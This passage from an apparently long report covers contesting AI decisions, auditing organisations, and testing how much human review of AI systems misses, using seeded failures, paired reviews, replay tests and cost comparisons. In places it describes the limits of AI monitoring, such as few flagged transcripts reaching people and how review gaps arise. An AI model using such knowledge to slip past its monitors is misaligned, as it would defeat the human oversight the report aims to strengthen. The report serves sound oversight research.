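Neither outcome study involved AI, and there seems to be no equivalent study of people who contest AI decisions. The Cook County figures are harder to apply to AI decisions than the other study's, because they come from 30-second hearings on poor screens. A company's reviewer is also less independent than a judge and usually decides from a file without seeing the person, so a video call would often be an improvement for a driver whose account has been closed.

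The finding about participation is more likely to carry over, because someone facing a distant and confusing procedure can give up in either setting. Participation greatly affects how many errors get corrected. Suppose a company wrongly closes 1,000 accounts, 10% of the owners object, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, so 80 people get their accounts back. Perfect reviewers would help only 20 more people, while doubling the number of objections would help 80 more.

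A company shouldn't treat a low number of objections as proof that its software is accurate. It could phone a random sample of people who did not object and ask whether they understood the decision, thought it was wrong and knew how to object.

### An audited organisation's reply

A remote auditor has particular reason to invite a reply, because she may have missed something that anyone on the site would know. For example, if she concludes from very quick acceptances in the triage tool's log that the nurses are careless, the hospital may be able to show that they examine the patient first.

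The following procedure is a proposal, and the time limits are only examples.

1. The auditor sends the draft finding with the requirement, the exact records and her reasoning. She labels anything she inferred rather than observed.
2. The organisation has ten working days to reply. It sorts its objections into wrong facts, missing context, disagreement about the requirement, and requests for confidentiality.
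3. For each claimed error of fact or missing piece of context, it supplies evidence. The auditor checks whether the evidence existed before the draft, and asks for neighbouring records so that the organisation cannot simply pick the most favourable one.
4. She keeps, changes or withdraws the finding, and logs each change with the reason for it and the person who asked for it.
5. If they still disagree, the organisation can appeal to someone at the auditing body who did not work on the audit. That person can change the finding but has to give written reasons.
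6. The report includes the organisation's remaining objections next to the finding. If it has not replied in time, the auditor goes ahead without a reply.

Without the deadline, an organisation could block a report by never finishing its comments. Confidentiality requests can have the same effect. OpenAI, for example, had a right to redact the report by Wijk and colleagues. Such a right can protect real secrets, but it can also remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing. The organisation should have to identify the specific harm that publishing a passage would cause, and the auditor should be free to say when she disagrees with a redaction. She should keep the original draft so that a later reviewer can see whether the finding became weaker without new evidence.

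Even accurate corrections can distort a report. Suppose an auditor makes 20 factual errors, ten that make the hospital look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. The hospital has good reason to point out the first ten but little reason to mention the others. If it points out only the first ten, the corrected report will be too favourable. The auditor can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of the factual claims that nobody challenged, and by letting nurses or patients' representatives comment on the draft too.

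### Designing a way to object

Nobody appears to have tested the following choices on disputes about AI decisions, but the Uber case and the court studies give reasons for each.

Both sides should work from the same record. If a reviewer is looking at 14 suspicious trips, the driver should receive the same numbered list, so that "trip 12" means the same trip to both. The company can hide passengers' names. It may also have a good reason to keep the software's exact thresholds secret, since fraudsters could use them to avoid detection, but a driver can usually answer an accusation without the thresholds as long as he knows which trips it concerns.

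The reviewer needs the power and time to change the outcome, and should not have taken part in the original decision. If she can only send a recommendation back to the team that closed the driver's account, the driver is in effect asking that team to admit a mistake. The company should postpone irreversible steps, such as deleting the driver's data, until she has decided.

The driver also needs a way to add facts the system never recorded. Suppose the software flags him for taking long detours, and he has a photograph of the flooded road he was avoiding. If the form offers only a list of standard reasons, he may have nowhere to put it. A free text box and file uploads would solve this, and a telephone line would help people who find writing difficult. If the reviewer accepts the explanation, the company should attach it to the records of those trips, or the software may flag him again for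 the same detours.

The reviewer should give reasons in writing and respond to what the person said. "We have reviewed your account and our decision is final" gives the driver no reason. A useful reply might read: "We accept that the road was flooded on 3 May. We are keeping the account closed because trips 12 and 14 took place at the same time in different cities." The driver can check those two trips, and if his phone was in for repair that day, he knows what evidence to send. Writing such a reply also forces the reviewer to find a specific reason.

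The company should have to grant an in-person meeting to anyone facing serious consequences who asks for one. If the decision-maker can refuse, the option can disappear in practice. *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon and Adelstein, 2020) explains that US law allows immigration courts to use video without the person's consent. In Eagly's data, judges granted an average of only 102 in-person hearings a year to detained people whose cases would otherwise have gone ahead by video. Requests fell from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, and several lawyers told Eagly they had stopped asking after a refusal.

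Meeting everyone in person would be expensive for a company whose reviewers work in another country. The company could limit the right to a meeting to cases where a decision takes away someone's livelihood or home, and hire a room and a trained local reviewer when somebody asks for one. Many people will still prefer a call, because a meeting may mean missing a day's work. They should be able to have a union representative or adviser beside them, and a way to speak to that person privately during the call.

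## Testing how much a review arrangement misses

An objection can correct an error only after someone notices it, so an operator has to test the review itself to learn how many failures go unnoticed. The operator can plant known faults among the cases, review the same cases by two methods, or ask reviewers to reconstruct a run when it already knows what happened.

### Planting known failures

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the triage tool described earlier, and a remote team reviews its logs. To test the team with seeded failures, the operator could proceed like this:

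1. List the kinds of failure that matter, using past incidents and complaints. Include silent defects and missing information, and grade each fault from subtle to obvious.
2. Copy ordinary cases and put one fault in each copy. Someone outside the review team confirms that the fault is real. Keep some copies unaltered.
3. Feed the copies in a few at a time, as early in the process as is safe. Tell the reviewers that seeds exist, but not which cases they are.
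4. Record where each seed dropped out. Count it as caught only if the reviewer named the actual fault.
5. Remove the seeds before anyone acts on them, then show the reviewers what they missed.

Where a seed enters the process matters, because one sent straight to a reviewer's screen tests only her reading. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If the company chose those 50 at random, a seed among the flagged transcripts would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. A reviewer's perfect score on the seeds she saw would therefore reveal very little about the whole arrangement. Some processes are too dangerous to seed from the start, though. A fake gun alert must never reach the police, so a test of a gun-alert system has to stop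 at the reviewer.

Seeded errors that are too obvious make the miss rate look lower than it is. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested an AI judge that checks whether answers match their sources. The judge caught 97.4% of citations that the researchers had swapped for ones from another website, but only 85.8% of altered values. A test with only the swapped citations would have shown a miss rate of 2.6%, even though the judge missed 14.2% of the altered values.

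Missing information may be even harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something. An operator who plants only wrong statements would not discover such a weakness.

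The operator also has to count false alarms, so some copies stay unaltered. The *EverydayBench* judge flagged 14 of 120 unaltered answers (11.7%). If real failures were as rare as guns in the school alerts, a reviewer who flagged unaltered answers at that rate would raise mostly false alarms, even if she caught every failure.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a test with both safeguards. They put 357 errors, at three levels of severity, into copies of 30 scientific papers and kept a clean copy of each. They limited each altered copy to four errors because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. Nearly every system they tested caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The designs of all three studies are useful for testing people, but the catch rates can't be applied to people because the reviewers were AI systems.

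### What a perfect score leaves open

A reviewer who catches all 60 seeded failures could still have a true miss rate as high as about 5%. With a long-run miss rate of 4.9%, she would have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.951⁶⁰), by the same formula used for samples of random transcripts.

If she catches all n seeds, the upper limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. She would have to catch all of 300 seeds to bring the limit down to 1%. One miss among 60 seeds raises the limit to almost 8%.

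Even a perfect score on a small test therefore proves little. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit caught 12 of 12 seeded defects and accepted 12 of 12 clean versions, but the 95% interval for each rate runs from 75.8% to 100%. The rule also applies only to failures like the seeded ones, so a test with sixty obvious faults doesn't measure how many subtle ones she would miss.

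### Reviewing the same cases twice

Seeded failures are artificial, so the operator should also compare methods on real failures, using a paired review in which both methods cover the same cases. The certification audits discussed earlier did not allow a good comparison because the remote and on-site auditors had assessed different organisations.

For the triage tool, one team could review shifts at 20 hospitals remotely while another reviews the same shifts on site, with neither team seeing the other's findings. The teams should be equally skilled, and they should swap methods halfway through so that any difference in skill does not favor one method. Afterwards, a referee who does not know which team reported each failure decides which failures are genuine. Otherwise, a method that produces more false alarms could appear to catch more failures.

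In an invented result, the referee confirms 45 failures.

| | Remote team found it | Remote team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site team found it | 30 | 12 |
| On-site team missed it | 3 | Unknown |

Remote review found 33 of the 45 known failures (73%) and on-site review found 42 (93%). McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It uses only the 15 failures that one team found and the other missed, because the 30 that both teams found favour neither method. If the methods were equally good, each of the 15 would be equally likely to have been found by either team.

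Fifteen tosses have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible results. Of these, 576 (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) contain three heads or fewer, so the chance of getting one is 1.76%. An equally lopsided result in favour of remote review would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure, giving p ≈ 0.035. The gap is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

Its size is much less certain. On-site review found 12 of the 15 disputed failures, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 52% to 96%. The test also treats every failure as a separate event. If one badly designed form caused eight of the 12, those eight would be one discovery, and the evidence would be much weaker.

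### Estimating what both methods missed

The unknown cell in the table matters too. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate it. They mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Here the on-site team's 42 failures are the marked fish. The remote team found 30 of them, or 71%. If it also found 71% of all the failures, its total of 33 implies

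N = 42 × 33 / 30 = 46.2

Together, the teams found 45 of an estimated 46.2 failures, so they missed about one. Remote review caught 71% of the estimated total and on-site review caught 91%, slightly less than their shares of the 45 known failures.

The calculation assumes that a failure one team finds is no easier than average for the other. In practice some failures are hard for everybody, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 60 failures, of two kinds:

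| | Number | Remote finds | On-site finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 40 | 80% | 95% | 30.4 |
| Hard failures | 20 | 10% | 30% | 0.6 |

On average the remote team finds 34, the on-site team finds 44, and both find 31. The estimate is 44 × 34 / 31, or about 48, which suggests that the teams together missed about one, but they missed 13, nearly all of them hard. The two results look almost the same as in the first example, so the operator could not detect the problem from the counts.

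The estimate is best read as a minimum. Seeded errors can help because the operator knows how many there are. Litvak could report that every system had missed seven errors only because he had planted them himself.

### Reconstructing a finished run

Seeded and paired tests count failures, but a reviewer may also have to explain what happened. To test whether reviewers can do this, the operator chooses a finished run and establishes what happened from the full logs, the tools' records and any files the agent changed. Reviewers then see only what their normal arrangement would show them and answer a fixed set of questions.

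*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, offers a model for the question sheet. Its reviewers read ten conversations in which an agent had to correct a mistake, and answered six questions about each, such as whether the user had agreed to the correction and whether the agent's statements matched the results from its tools. They had to answer "Unsure" whenever the record did not settle a question, a rule similar to the "I cannot tell" button for remote assistants. Both human reviewers agreed on all 60 answers. This is reassuring, but the questions may have been too easy to distinguish a good arrangement from a poor one.

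The operator can use the same questions to find out where information is lost. Suppose reviewers with the usual summary and trace answer 39 of 60 questions correctly, get 9 wrong and are unsure about 12. A similar group with the full record answers 51 correctly. The display then accounts for about 12 of the 21 questions the first group did not answer correctly. The other 9 are due to how reviewers read the record, so a better display could not recover them.

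The answer key needs care because people can reasonably disagree about where a run went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs and found that the first error came a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, it came before the step that people had marked as decisive. These figures are tentative because Wang and colleagues used an AI model to find the first errors. But both answers can be right, since an agent may misread a policy at step 5 and pay the wrong refund at step 40. The question sheet should have separate questions about where the error began and where someone could still have stopped it.

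### Replaying a run to check the diagnosis

A reviewer's explanation of a failure can sound right and still be wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tested explanations by acting on them in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. After a run failed, an overseer read the whole record, named one step and proposed one action to replace it. The software restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue.

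Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help, so each test had a control. The software also replayed the agent's original action from the same step. It repeated both versions five times, and the score was

success rate with the correction − success rate without it

In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about his compensation. Several overseers proposed a complete one. With that correction, the agent succeeded in all five replays, compared with one of five without it, for a score of 80 percentage points. Another overseer made things worse by changing a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five replays with that change but succeeded in three of five without it. Comparing against uncorrected replays matters because agents replayed from a random step with no correction still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

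The best of 13 overseers raised the success rate on 62 failed runs by 51 percentage points, but Canale and Soulis found no statistically reliable difference between any two of the overseers.

They also tested five overseers live, on 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed. The overseer saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect and could step in once, without knowing how the run would end. Each overseer wrongly stepped in on one to eight of the 25 good runs. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards but by only 31 when it watched live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. Three other models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two.

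All of the overseers were AI models, so the study cannot show how well people diagnose failures, or whether they lose as much when they have to judge live. It also covers only honest mistakes made by agents built on small models in one simulated business. Still, the method would work just as well for corrections that people propose, if the operator can restore the system's earlier state exactly. This is often possible at a software company but not in an emergency department.

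### How much human review is enough

Catching more failures usually takes more reading, and several works from 2026 calculate how much. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) start from the share of an AI system's errors that escape review. Reviewers who choose cases at random have to review 90% of all decisions to keep that share to at most 10%.

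Reviewers can check fewer decisions if each one comes with a confidence score. In the simplest method, they check every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-check a small share of the rest. If they spot-check 5%, each error they find there represents about 20 similar ones, so the method raises the threshold sharply. With a 10% limit, it raises the threshold 170 times as far after such an error as it lowers it after an error among the low-scoring decisions. The method works even if the scores are inaccurate, though reviewers then have to check more decisions.

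The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the chosen limit can be as large as

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η is the size of each adjustment, γ is the share of spot checks and n is the expected number of errors. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the gap could be 30 percentage points after 100 errors and one point after 3,000.

Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human auditor is always right, but the remote team in the paired example found only 73% of the known failures. If that team reviewed a random 90% of decisions, 34% of errors would escape (1 − 0.9 × 0.73). Even if it reviewed every decision, 27% would escape, so getting below 27% would require better review.

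A reviewer who always checks ten claims gets much less assurance about a long report than a short one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. A reviewer checks some claims at random and passes the document if she finds nothing wrong. For at least 80% of passed documents to contain no false claims, she has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90%, she has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

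People have to measure an AI judge's errors before they can correct for them, so using one may not save labour. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairs of an AI model and an AI judge on a set of exam questions. Even under favourable assumptions, only six pairs needed fewer human checks than having people mark a random sample. One judge was right 84% of the time but would still have required four times as many human checks as random sampling. It accepted too many wrong answers, so its verdicts were little help in estimating how many answers were right.

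Too little checking can also increase the total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a fraud team that lets software decide alone only after enough human checks have shown it is safe. On one dataset, checking 5% of the automated decisions left people reviewing 27.0% of all cases. Checking 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the evidence arrived sooner. Checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

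### Using the results to change the arrangement

When the total number of missed seeds reveals a problem, the stage at which each one dropped out shows where it is. The table gives an invented example with 60 seeds in each test.

| Seeds remaining | First test | After a new sampling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded | 58 | 58 |
| Selected | 40 | 56 |
| Delivered legibly | 38 | 54 |
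| Caught | 30 | 43 |

In the first test, the sampling rule lost 18 seeds, more than any other stage, so the operator changes the rule. The second test needs new seeds, because reviewers may remember the old ones. It shows that the change worked and that the largest loss is now in reading, where 11 seeds are lost. The operator could next try a different display or more time per case, and then test again.

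Testing should still cover the whole review arrangement, not just its parts. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compares ways of choosing among AI reviewers that check another system's answers. On one set of exam questions, choosing a reviewer by the final results of the review was 2.94 percentage points more accurate than choosing the one that did best on its own. On numerical reports, the method of choosing made no difference.

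The auditor should also decide in advance what would make her visit. Once a bad result arrives, the operator has every reason to explain it away, and she may be glad to avoid the journey. For the triage tool, she could agree to go if:

- the remote team misses 25 or more of 60 new seeds
- logs are missing for any shift and the hospital cannot explain why
- a complaint turns out to be justified in a case that remote review had passed
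- reviewers answer "Unsure" to more than a fifth of the reconstruction questions, even with the full record
- a random visit to another hospital reveals a serious kind of failure that remote review has never reported

She can calculate the limit of 25 misses. If the team goes on missing about 17 seeds in 60, as in the second test, chance alone will produce 25 or more misses in about 2% of tests. If the team's miss rate rises to 50%, about 92% of tests will reach the limit. A lower limit would catch smaller declines but cause more needless trips.

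*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes similar commitments for AI companies. Auditors would question developers in person, without AI help, to see whether they understand the work they approved. A failed audit would halt the release of anything that depends on that work, and repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release. The paper proposes choosing some audits at random and others because of warning signs, since a small random sample can easily miss uncommon failures.

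### Comparing three budgets

Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage tool and have 100 failures between them, all of a kind that a remote review or a visit can find. A remote review costs $1,000 per hospital and a visit costs $4,000. These figures are invented, but the catch rates come from the paired example, where remote review caught 73% of failures and visits caught 93%. A visit after a remote review catches the remaining 27%, which only the on-site team found (12 of 45).

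| Plan | Cost | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Remote review of all 100 hospitals | $100,000 | 73 |
| Visits to 40 hospitals | $160,000 | 37 |
| Visits to all 100 hospitals | $400,000 | 93 |
| Remote review of all 100, then 15 random visits | $160,000 | 77 |
| Remote review of all 100, then visits to the 15 worst hospitals | $160,000 | 84 |

With $160,000, visits alone find half as many failures as remote review alone, because they leave 60 hospitals unchecked. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) reports the same trade-off in audits of AI-written design programs, where more thorough checks covered fewer tasks and so could make the overall conclusion less reliable.

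The last row assumes that the remote reviews correctly identify 15 hospitals with 40 of the 100 failures. Visiting those hospitals finds about 11 more failures for $60,000, or roughly $5,600 each. The other 85 hospitals have only 60 failures, so visiting them as well would cost about $21,000 for each extra failure found. If a missed failure costs less than $5,600, remote review alone is enough. If it costs more than $21,000, the best plan is to add a visit to every hospital. Between those figures, the mixed plan is best. For a tool that decides how soon emergency patients see a doctor, a missed failure could easily cost more than $21,000.

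False alarms can change the ranking. If each remote review raises two false alarms that cost $200 each to investigate, every plan with remote review costs $40,000 more.

Mixed review also needs a rule for cases that one method has already handled. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, cases that the AI had flagged received no ordinary review afterwards, so any flagged error that a reviewer failed to correct remained. In the hospital example, visitors should therefore recheck a few problems that the remote team believes it has solved. As with the choice of shifts to observe, the group should also choose a few of its 15 visits at random.
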